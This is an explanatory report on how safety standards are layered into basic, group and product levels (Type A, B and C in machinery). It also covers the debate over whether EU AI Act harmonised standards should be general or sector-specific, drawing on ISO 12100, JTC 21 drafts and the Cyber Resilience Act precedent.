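# Type A, B and C safety standards as a model for organising AI standards

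## How basic, group and product safety standards fit together

A safety standard is a document in which manufacturers, engineers, regulators and others with a stake agree on how to make a kind of product acceptably safe. The best-known international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic goods. Both are federations of national bodies, and both leave the drafting to technical committees. Hundreds of subjects have their own committee, such as industrial trucks or the safety of machinery in general. Companies mostly follow the standards by choice, though laws often give them a reason to.

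Safety engineers arrange standards in three layers so that committees don't each have to settle the same questions, such as how hot a surface may be if people can touch it, or how far a guard must stand from a blade. A few general standards set out the concepts and method for a whole field. A middle layer covers hazards and safeguards that many products share, and a large bottom layer covers single kinds of product in detail. Some people planning standards for artificial intelligence, chiefly those meant to support the European Union's AI Act, want to use the same arrangement.

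### The two guides behind the layers

The general definitions come from the current edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A safe product therefore still carries some risk. ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong.

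Guide 51 then sorts safety standards by their reach:

- A basic safety standard contains fundamental concepts, principles and requirements that apply to a wide range of products and systems.
- A group safety standard contains safety aspects that apply to several products, or to a family of similar ones, and that concern more than one committee.
- A product safety standard contains safety aspects for one product or family of products, within the scope of a single committee.

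A remaining class covers standards that address safety among other matters. Whether a standard counts as a group or a product standard depends partly on how many committees have an interest in its subject. Product standards should cite group and basic standards as far as possible, group standards should cite basic ones, and each specialised document should keep to its own subject.

Drafters also have to decide who will do the risk assessment. A committee can assess the known hazards of a specific product itself and write the results into the standard. Or it can supply only a method and leave the assessment to the reader, usually the manufacturer. ISO/IEC give the machinery standard ISO 12100 as an example of this second approach. This choice explains much of the difference between general standards, which mostly contain a method, and product standards, which mostly contain the results of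 an assessment.

For electrical standards, IEC Guide 104 adds rules about which committees may write which publications. The current edition (IEC, 2019) is mandatory for every IEC committee that deals with safety. A committee must be assigned a "horizontal safety function" to write basic safety publications, or a "group safety function" to write group safety publications. IEC's Advisory Committee on Safety makes the assignment, and the Standardization Management Board confirms it. Any committee may apply, but it has to define the safety aspect or product group clearly, show that several committees would benefit, and supply a draft scope for the first publication. The advisory committee then looks for overlaps and contradictions with existing publications, and checks that the committees that would use the new one formally support it.

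Product committees' responsibilities under the guide, in turn, include applying the basic and group publications and sending requests for new work on a shared subject to the committee that holds the function. That committee must develop its publications with its customers and monitor how they use them. Together with Guide 51's rule on references, this means that a committee writing a standard for one appliance should cite the shared publication where one exists and use its own text only for what is specific to that appliance.

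Guide 104 limits "safety" to the safety of persons, domestic animals, livestock and property. Guide 51 also counts damage to the environment as harm, while ISO 12100 deals only with injury and damage to people's health.

### Types A, B and C in machinery

The labels A, B and C for these layers come from machinery safety. ISO 12100 is the Type A standard, the single general document on which the rest of the system builds. Two successive drafts to replace its 2010 edition failed to win approval, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by a compliance software vendor. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the start of the ballot on a third. The definitions of the three types have stayed essentially the same throughout, and the following roughly paraphrases those in the second draft, from ISO (2025). Type A standards give basic concepts,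 design principles and general aspects that apply to all machinery. Type B standards deal with one safety aspect (Type B1), such as noise, surface temperature or safety distances, or with safeguards (Type B2), such as guards, interlocks and two-hand controls. Type C standards set detailed safety requirements for a particular machine or group of machines.

Safety standards for machines and electrical goods use terms that are easy to confuse. An IEC "basic safety publication" covers one safety aspect across many products, so its content resembles that of a Type B standard more than a Type A one. An IEC "group safety publication" covers all the safety aspects of a group of products that two or more committees share, and IEC intends it mainly as a stand-alone product standard.

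| | Concepts and method | One shared hazard or safeguard | A kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Basic safety standard | Group safety standard | Product safety standard |
| Machinery | Type A | Type B | Type C |
| Electrical goods | Guide 51 itself, with IEC Guide 116 on risk assessment for low-voltage equipment | Basic safety publication | Product safety standard, or group safety publication where committees share the products |

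ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on how the types of standard work together, describes Type C drafting teams that include manufacturers and health and safety bodies and are familiar with the machine's design, practical use and accident history. A Type C standard has to state which machines it covers, which significant hazards it deals with, what measures reduce the risk, and how to verify those measures. It also has to add something to what Type A and B standards already contain. The detailed drafting rules are in ISO Guide 78. ISO began revising the guide on 2 April 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery*, the German standards body's entry for the project, which dates the previous edition to December 2012.

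### A driverless truck, layer by layer

One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse, also sold as an automated guided vehicle or an autonomous mobile robot. Under ISO 12100, the designer first defines the limits of the machine: what it carries, how fast it goes, how long it should last, who will be near it, and how people might predictably misuse it, for instance by riding on the load. The designer then looks for hazards over the truck's whole life, from delivery to scrapping. One hazard is that the truck could run into somebody or crush them against a rack.

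The designer estimates the risk of each hazard from the severity of the harm and its probability. Probability depends in turn on how much people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. A visitor who does not expect a quiet truck to come round the corner is worse placed on that last point than a trained warehouse worker. If the risk needs reducing, the measures follow a fixed order:

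1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks the risk at its source, for example through a lower top speed.
2. Safeguards protect people from what design cannot reasonably remove. On the truck this could be a scanner that detects a person and triggers a stop.
3. Information for use, such as warnings and the instruction handbook, deals with the risk that remains.

ISO and IEC put safe design first, guards second and instructions last because of how each tends to fail. Design features are likely to keep working, but even good guards can break or be defeated, and users may ignore instructions. The designer repeats the process of assessing and reducing risk until the risk is low enough, and checks whether any measure creates a new danger. For example, if a truck brakes very hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian, its load may fly off and hit one.

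With the scanner, protection depends on a control system working when it is needed. Engineers call this functional safety, and a Type B standard, ISO 13849-1, covers it for machinery. The standard uses performance levels from a, the least demanding, to e. The designer uses the elements of risk from the ISO 12100 assessment to select a required performance level for the stopping function, then has to show that the actual system reaches it. ISO 13849-1 applies only where a safeguard relies on the control system, so a performance level "makes no sense for a slipping hazard", as ISO put it in the 2025 draft.

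*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists five factors that go into a performance level: the category (the system's architecture, including whether it tolerates faults), the mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage (how much of the dangerous failure the system can detect by itself), protection against failures with a common cause, and the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. In the paper's example, the external chain that detects a person and triggers a reaction reaches level e, with Category 4 architecture, diagnostic coverage of at least 99% and at least 65 points for measures against common-cause failure. The humanoid robot's own reaction chain has no established failure probability, and so no performance level. The external chain's high level is of little use without evidence that the robot will react reliably.

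The truck also has its own standard, ISO 3691-4. The 2023 edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks*, is identified in its introduction as a Type C standard. It covers braking, speed control, stability, load handling and the detection of people in the truck's path, and includes tests for that detection. An annex sets requirements for the warehouse itself, because the state of the operating zone strongly affects whether the truck can run safely. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the central requirement from the 2020 edition, that the truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. The clause expressly excludes a person who steps into the truck's path. A general standard cannot include this kind of exclusion, because it depends on knowing what trucks and pedestrians do in aisles.

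A Type C standard can also fix the required performance level, so the designer doesn't have to derive it. ISO 3691-4 has a clause on the safety-related parts of the control system, and its introduction lists performance levels among the matters its drafters considered. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1:2025 requires performance level d for Class II robots and level b for Class I.

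ISO's 2021 report recommends that designers start with the most specific layer by looking for a Type C standard, then check that its scope fits the machine and that it covers all the significant hazards. If it meets both conditions, the designer applies its measures and need not estimate the covered risks individually, because the committee that wrote the standard has already done so. If it meets them only partly, the designer uses ISO 12100 for the rest, with help from Type B standards. If no Type C standard exists, the designer must apply the general method in ISO 12100 to the whole machine. In every case, the designer documents the route taken.

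Product standards often cover only some of a product's hazards. The final draft of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) excludes noise, vibration and laser radiation, as well as the extra hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres and public areas. The maker of a truck for a frozen-food warehouse therefore still has to do a risk assessment, even with a product standard. A product standard can also lag behind the group standards it cites. The draft cites the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, a group standard, although a 2023 edition now exists. When a standard cites a dated edition, only that edition applies, so improvements to the group standard reach trucks only when the truck committee revises its own document.

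Even for Type C standards, the right level of detail is debatable. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* calls the detection requirements ambiguous and general because they permit several control designs. Some of that generality is deliberate, since ISO's report says Type C standards should, as far as possible, state objectives rather than prescribe designs, to avoid restricting engineers more than necessary. Guide 51 recommends a middle course of requiring verifiable performance, such as a stopping distance in metres at a given speed.

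### When standards conflict, and why the layers exist

Where a Type C standard differs from a Type A or Type B standard, the Type C standard takes precedence. This rule appears in the 2025 draft of ISO 12100 and in ISO's published truck standard. The truck standard applies it only to machines designed and built to that Type C standard, so a manufacturer cannot use a lenient clause and ignore the rest. The rule exists because machines vary so much. A safety distance that suits most machines may be unworkable on one of them, and the committee that knows that machine is best placed to recognise this.

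The precedence rule is in slight tension with one purpose of layering, which is to prevent contradictions. IEC assigns shared subjects to particular committees to keep publications consistent, avoid duplicated work and contradictory requirements, make documents shorter and cheaper, and help engineers of different disciplines understand each other. Machinery standards also add detail where the product is known. Where contradictions remain, the precedence rule determines in advance which document a manufacturer should follow.

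These are stated aims, and the documents contain no measurements of how far the system achieves them. There is some evidence of its drawbacks. The 2025 draft includes an annex on using ISO 12100 with ISO 13849-1, which ISO added because readers had found it hard to understand how the two fit together. Both standards are central to the system, and engineers use them side by side.

### What each layer is worth in law

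In the European Union, a standard can acquire legal weight. EU product laws state essential requirements in fairly broad terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that support them. Once a reference to a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to it meets the essential requirements it covers, according to a Commission decision on machinery standards on EUR-Lex. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it must show compliance without this presumption of conformity.

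A Type A standard alone does not give the full presumption of conformity. According to the European annexes to ISO's 2025 draft, ISO 12100 provides an essential framework, but applying it alone "is not sufficient to ensure conformity" with the relevant essential requirements of either the Machinery Directive or the Machinery Regulation that replaces it. A manufacturer can follow the standard's method for choosing safeguards and still choose one the law does not accept.

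The dispute over the redrafting of ISO 12100 is an example. For moving transmission parts, the Machinery Regulation allows only fixed guards or interlocking movable guards. IBF Solutions reports that the second draft also permitted other protective devices where guards were not practicable, and that the French labour ministry objected. The third draft removed this option. The ministry also objected to how the draft's main flowchart used "tolerable risk", since a manufacturer might stop there before taking every step the regulation requires. The drafters left the flowchart unchanged and instead used annexes to the 2025 draft to instruct European readers to read "tolerable risk" as "residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after protective measures are taken.

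Type C standards, the most detailed layer, carry more legal weight. According to the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, which ISO's draft quotes, applying one confers a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements it covers. This holds only if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the standard's scope and the significant hazards it addresses match the machine. The freezer truck would only partly meet this condition.

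The AI Act uses the same legal device. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use or the product they are part of. Providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep records, enable human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards at the Commission's request. They go beyond the harms in Guide 51 because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Legislators have since removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Act calls for AI standards to be consistent with existing sectoral product standards, but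 it does not require them to be organised in layers.

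## The case for general AI standards with sector standards built on them

The AI Act does not specify how its standards should be arranged, but the Commission favoured general ones from the start. It sent request M/593 to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission wanted standards for the risks common to AI systems in general, and that these may, and where relevant should, include specifications for particular domains and uses.

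In June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with a new request, M/613, to match the final Act and set a new deadline, but it kept the scope. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. None of these is a sector or a product, and a hospital, a bank and a factory would all need most of them.

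Sector detail is mostly optional in the 2025 text. The standards "may" contain "vertical specifications" for certain sectors and may cover particular uses such as biometrics. The Commission accepts that a committee cannot always write for each intended purpose, but the committee must then at least offer a range of technical options so that manufacturers can choose those that suit their system's purpose. The wording on accuracy is firmer, since the standards must include metrics specific to certain systems where there is good reason for them.

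The ten areas also have to form one system with a common set of terms. Two drafting rules complicate a layered structure, though. The European Commission tells committees to avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. It also says that committees cannot claim a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard. Machinery committees routinely cite shared standards. A sector committee for AI could do the same, but the manufacturer would get its presumption of conformity from the general standard, not from the citation.

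### Reasons to begin with the general layer

One argument for general standards is that they cover products that have no standard of their own. A machine designer who finds no Type C standard can fall back on ISO 12100, and most providers of high-risk AI will also lack a product-specific standard for some time. Makers of warehouse trucks have had a product committee for decades, but the maker of a tool that grades exams or sorts job applications may have none.

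Another reason for general standards is that AI systems in different sectors share many weaknesses. A vision model on a warehouse truck and one that reads X-rays both depend on representative training data, and both may get worse when somebody installs a new camera or scanner. If each sector decided separately what counts as representative data, a company selling to both could face two definitions.

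JTC 21's leaders took a similar position at a Commission workshop in February 2022. StandICT.eu's *Workshop “Horizontal/Vertical Standardisation for AI”* (2022) reports that the vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, wanted a cross-sector approach and as few standards as possible, partly to help small companies. Koen Cobbaert of Philips listed subjects on which standards need to agree, including terminology, risk management, human oversight and data governance. His list overlaps heavily with the Commission's ten areas. The chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, pointed out that general standards largely develop from specific uses. If so, sector experts have to contribute early, even if their own standards come later.

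In 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, developed the idea further in a policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief, which gives its authors' views and not an official position, predicts that a small number of standards will contain the core requirements for all sectors. These would refer to other documents for detail on particular types of system. Committees would add requirements for one sector, or for one technology such as computer vision, only when necessary.

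The main reason is that no committee can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or list every useful way for people to oversee one. It can, however, require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they chose are appropriate, and specify how they must test them and what evidence to keep. For logging, for example, a general standard can fix the minimum information every system must record, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. It can also set rules for drawing up a logging plan, in which the provider decides what else its system should record.

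The JRC also warned that a large number of abstract requirements would do more harm than good, and asked for standards that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible for a standard to be both generic and sensitive to context. That seems too pessimistic for logging, because a timestamp means the same thing in a bank as in a hospital. Their view is more plausible for robustness, the subject of their paper.

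### KAN's advice to sector committees

KAN, the German Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, argues in *Standardization of AI* (2025) that sector committees, for example in machinery, should wait for the generic AI standards instead of writing AI requirements of their own. They should then refer to the generic standards wherever possible and build on them where required. KAN considers it essential that standards supporting EU product law don't contradict each other, and a machine that contains AI could easily fall under several of them. The document is a joint position of German employers, employees, federal and regional governments and the statutory accident insurers.

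KAN also wants the general layer to treat risk as ISO 12100 does, not as ISO 31000 does. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, focuses on risks to organisations. A company may take a risk in the hope of gain, but when a machine injures a worker or a system violates someone's rights, the effect on that person is always negative and affects the organisation only indirectly. JRC made much the same complaint about existing international AI standards. The mismatch has had practical consequences. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the Act.

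JTC 21's draft risk management standard largely does what KAN asked. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on the principles of product safety, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. Its process follows much the same steps as ISO 12100, with fundamental rights as the main addition. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft gives no acceptable levels. It allows for other standards that require specific methods for a particular system, and a sector committee could add its detail in such a standard.

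KAN's position on functional safety is more cautious. It wants AI systems to meet the protection goals and levels in the generic functional safety standards, using methods adapted to AI. But it accepts that the established methods cannot yet describe and evaluate all AI processes, so engineers will have to judge in each case how far those methods help. Where AI performs a safety function, the manufacturer must show that a wrong decision by the AI cannot make the whole product unsafe. On the warehouse truck, a conventional scanner could still trigger a stop when the camera's AI misses a person.

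The weak point of KAN's advice is the time it takes to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. Partly because the standards were missing, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sector committee that starts only when the generic standards are final will lose much of this extra time.

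A sector committee may also have to build on a general standard that is about to change. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the formal vote on any draft that passes public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, which JTC 21 begins preparing immediately after publication. Sector committees could limit the delay by studying the hazards and accident history of their products now and adding the AI requirements later. KAN objects only to sector committees writing their own AI requirements.

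### A layered scheme for robustness

Tamponi and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for layered standards, using robustness as their test case. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but gives no metrics or thresholds. They treat robustness as stable performance and split it into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which changes in the input, or perturbations, the system has to withstand.

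The answers depend on the use. A filter that selects videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most of them, even if it raises some false alarms. The relevant perturbations depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. For example, images may be degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, while text may contain typos or changes of style.

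The paper compares two published studies of classifiers that detect disease in medical images. Both classifiers are convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image analysis, but the researchers tested them very differently.

| | Kidney cancer classifier | Tuberculosis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
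| Test data | University of Aachen | The same hospital, and a US dataset |
| Perturbation | Deliberate manipulation of the images, by six methods at three strengths each | A different population of patients |
| Measures | AUROC before and after, and how often attacks succeeded | AUROC before and after |

AUROC measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases. A standard that required only this measure would suit both systems, but it would not specify how to handle the images in between. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context can lead to very different assessments.

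The comparison is only suggestive, because it shows what two research teams chose to test, which may be less than the testing each classifier needs. The kidney classifier also moved between institutions, and a hospital might want to know how well either system works on both manipulated images and new patients. Both systems also belong to medical imaging, so a single standard for AI in healthcare would still have to distinguish between them. Dividing standards by sector therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

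The proposed framework deals with this by going below the level of the sector. It has four main parts:

- Horizontal standards set out principles, shared terms, general good practice and the minimum evidence a provider must produce. They also link to the more detailed documents.
- Domain standards identify the risks in a field such as healthcare over the life of a system, and turn legal duties into measurable criteria.
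- A perturbation taxonomy for each domain lists what can disturb a system, depending on its use, data and model, along with root causes and ways to reduce the effect.
- A repository, run by the European standards bodies, collects recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks with their limitations. Providers can propose new methods and share experience.

The maker of the tuberculosis classifier, for example, would take its definition of robustness from the horizontal standard. Following the healthcare standard, it would consider differences between patient populations, and it would use the taxonomy to trace these to likely causes, such as other scanners or a different mix of lung diseases. In the repository, it would then find a suggested way of testing across hospitals and a list of suitable sandboxes, which are test environments that national authorities supervise.

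The proposal includes the repository because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while a standard takes years to write and revise. However, methods that providers contribute would be only informative until the standards bodies make an official update, so following them before then would not by itself bring a presumption of conformity. The repository could also be hard to keep up to date. Tamponi and colleagues point to an existing OECD catalogue of tools and metrics as a possible reference, but say that it is out of date. Their framework has not been implemented, and they do not estimate its running costs.

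### JTC 21's standards in layers

Most of JTC 21's work fits in the upper two layers. The table places its main standards by comparison with machinery standards. The placements are an interpretation, since the committee's work list does not use the letters A, B and C.

| Layer | Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
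| A | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| B | Trustworthiness: logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Under development; draft of part 1 dated July 2026 |
| B | Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development |
| B | Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development |
| B | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft dated July 2026 |
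| C | One kind of AI product or use | None | Empty |

The list of projects comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July. The dates for logging and cybersecurity are those of the Slovenian drafts, listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). In October 2026 the European Parliament still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

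EN 18286 applies to organisations that provide AI systems and "is not specific to any sector" (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission announced the publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date of the standard's legal effect.

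EN 18286 is also the weakest fit in the table. ISO 12100 covers how to design a safe machine, whereas EN 18286 is a quality management standard and covers how a company should organise itself. It belongs with Type A only because it applies to every provider. The risk management draft is much closer to ISO 12100.

The closest thing to a sector document on the Luxembourg list is a planned guidance report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure. A draft on accurate computer vision, prEN 18281, is narrower than the other standards, but it covers a technique that trucks, medical scanners and shop cameras could all use, rather than a product. The list names only 17 of the 35 projects under development, so the others could include a smaller sector document. Still, one would expect few or no sector standards at this stage, because the Commission made sector specifications largely optional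 and KAN wants sector committees to wait.

JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on the architecture of the standards and how they relate to each other. The report may clarify the arrangement, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as an informative document that contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity.

### Who uses the letters

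Proposals that apply the names Type A, B and C to AI standards are hard to find. JRC, KAN and Tamponi and colleagues all favour general standards with more specific ones below them, but none uses the letters. KAN comes closest, since it names ISO 12100 as the model for assessing risk. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also looked to standards in more established sectors for the structure and level of detail AI standards should have.

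The Commission uses the Type A, B and C labels for standards under a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software. It has requested 41 standards to support the Act, 15 horizontal and 26 vertical. A Commission chart in CEN-CENELEC's *Standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), slides from a March 2025 webinar, labels the general framework Type A. Type B covers vulnerability handling and technical measures that suit any product. Type C covers "important" products, such as routers and operating systems, and "critical" ones, such as smart cards. A Commission official, Föhrenbach, was still using the chart a year later in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

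In a draft of the request, the European Commission justified this approach by citing the law's broad scope. A generic framework, method and taxonomy would let committees develop further product standards as the market needed them. One working group writes all 15 horizontal standards and, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 13/WG 9*, helps keep the product standards consistent with them. The Commission's reasoning also applies to the AI Act, which covers a very wide range of systems too. JTC 21's scope similarly includes guidance to other committees that deal with AI.

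The precedent is a less helpful guide to the order of work. The slides set deadlines of August 2026 for the framework, October 2026 for the product standards and October 2027 for the general technical measures, so product committees were supposed to finish a year before some of the general standards were due. The framework was also late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates its publication to 18 November 2026, after the deadline for the product standards, which the Commission still expects to build on the framework.

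The two laws also differ in which standards give a presumption of conformity. In the webinar slides, CEN-CENELEC lists it as a feature of the vertical cybersecurity standards and describes the horizontal ones as "provid[ing] elements" for them. This resembles machinery, where ISO 12100 alone is not enough. For AI, a general standard already gives a presumption of conformity, and no sector standards below it supply the detail. JTC 21's general standards therefore have to be precise enough for an authority to check a provider against them directly.

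## The case for letting sectors set the detail

A general standard has to be precise and still suit every system it covers. Mélanie Gornet, who wrote her doctoral thesis on AI regulation at Télécom Paris, thinks the variety of systems under the AI Act makes this very hard, so she wants standards to focus on particular sectors and uses. Industry associations also want sectors to set the detail, but mainly because their members already follow product safety law and don't want a second set of rules.

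### Why general AI standards stay vague

The AI Act applies the same obligations to every high-risk system, whatever its sector or purpose. Gornet (2024), in *Too broad to handle*, argues that this forces standards to stay general, because committees struggle to define technical requirements without knowing the context. Standards for single sectors could be stricter. For instance, a standard for hiring tools could name the groups of applicants whose results a provider must compare, a requirement that would be useless for software that monitors a power grid. Gatzioura, Moulos and Baranowska (2026), in *Vertical Standardisation for High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, propose a sector framework for hiring.

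Gornet's thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), gives a second reason for the vagueness. Defining terms such as fairness means choosing between values, even though the terms look technical. Standards bodies avoid the choice by writing in general terms, so their standards repeat ethics charters, the non-binding lists of principles that came before the Act. She expected JTC 21's trustworthiness framework to run the same risk and largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

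Gornet also disputes that horizontal standards are necessarily a first step towards vertical ones, whereas KAN wants sector committees to wait for the general standards. It is less clear how strict her vertical standards could be. She argues in her thesis that AI standards should address ethics and fundamental rights through good practice rather than by setting thresholds. A hiring standard might then prescribe which groups to compare, but not how large a difference between them is acceptable.

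### What JTC 21's experts described

For the thesis, Gornet interviewed experts who draft the AI standards in JTC 21. Several computer scientists felt out of place because the discussions were more strategic than technical. One said that drafting high-level requirements was "not our job". Another used legal knowledge of the AI Act more often than technical knowledge of AI.

Interviewees also described how large companies can slow or block a text, since committees decide by consensus and a company can place staff in several national delegations. One expert presented a proposal and, within ten seconds, drew objections from seven people from seven countries, all of whom worked for the same company under the same team leader. Another said that anyone who wants to stop a standard can spend three hours on a single paragraph until the others give up. Industry experts replied that companies contribute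 expertise and resources that nobody else can offer.

A poor definition in the general layer affects every document below it, even though shared vocabulary is normally an advantage of that layer. JTC 21 adopted an international standard on AI terms, and one interviewee complained that its definition of transparency covers a system's outputs but not the system itself. Any later standard on transparency has to use that definition.

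These accounts support Gornet's description of the standards better than they support her remedy. Some of the vagueness seems to come from who takes part and how new the subject is, and limiting a committee to a single sector would not by itself change either. A committee for one industry could depend even more on a few large manufacturers. Gornet accepts that vertical standards have limits too.

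### What 23 organisations expected

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees. Companies in regulated sectors seemed better prepared. Larger healthcare organisations could draw on their experience with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and one healthcare provider was fairly confident because it already had suitable procedures for managing data. Companies in education had no comparable experience and found the AI requirements hard to interpret.

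This supports building on sector law where it exists. But providers in education and hiring, who need the most guidance, have no product safety regime to get it from.

Even experienced companies had trouble where laws overlapped. One healthcare provider knew that medical device law covered its imaging tools, but was less sure what applied once it added language processing. A legal technology start-up found it hard to combine logging requirements with professional secrecy, because secrecy laws differ between member states. A general logging standard cannot easily resolve that conflict.

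Greater detail also worried some of the companies it might help. Financial technology firms feared that overly prescriptive requirements would favour established institutions over start-ups. Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and one medical technology company put certification at more than €200,000. These were forecasts, since the standards were unfinished, and the sample was small. Kilian also has a professional interest in the subject, because he runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

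Kilian and colleagues recommend aligning sector standards with the AI Act and adapting existing frameworks instead of creating new ones. They also want far fewer than the roughly 35 standards then planned. The Commission had criticised that number too, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an OECD summary of the study. Gornet's proposal could easily increase the number, since each sector would need at least one document of its own.

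Some sectors had already started writing AI standards without JTC 21. By March 2025 the British Standards Institution had published BS 30440 on validating AI in healthcare, and ISO had published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles. An aviation standard was in preparation. Kilian and colleagues thought the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 could incorporate the AI Act's requirements.

### The industry case against a second set of rules

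By early 2026 the argument had moved from standards to the AI Act itself. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A then contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under these laws, alongside the laws' own requirements. For products under Section B, which includes laws on cars and aircraft, the high-risk requirements take effect only once they are written into the sector's own law.

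The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move all twelve to Section B, and the European Parliament adopted that position in March 2026. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) defends the move by arguing that the maker of an industrial robot or an AI medical device has to run two separate assessments that largely overlap.

DIGITALEUROPE overstates the problem. As it acknowledges later in the same document, the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the sector's assessment, and one certification body may check both sets of requirements. The remaining complaint is that a manufacturer must meet both in full even where they overlap.

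Sector rules and general AI rules can also use different concepts. Medical device law weighs risk against clinical benefit, so a device may carry a serious risk if it does enough good. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. DIGITALEUROPE concludes that general AI standards will be of limited use to makers of medical devices. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because JTC 21's draft on risk management leaves room for a sector committee to add rules for weighing risk against clinical benefit.

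Another argument is that manufacturers may need outside certification because some AI standards don't yet exist. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. If the product contains high-risk AI, to do this the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, for all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Otherwise, it needs an outside certification body, known as a notified body. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act.

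DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the double regime would cost 2.2 million manufacturers €31 billion over five years. That averages about €14,000 each, but it estimates initial costs of nearly €600,000 for a 50-person company that adds an AI safety component. A small share of manufacturers would therefore bear most of the cost.

Critics called the proposal a way to avoid the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE reports that TÜV AI.Lab, which is part of the testing and certification industry, found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of the twelve product laws. The TIC Council, also from that industry, warned of a five-to-ten-year gap in the rules. The Commission argued that moving AI requirements into separate sector laws would produce inconsistent standards, and 32 organisations, including consumer and doctors' groups, signed an open letter against the move.

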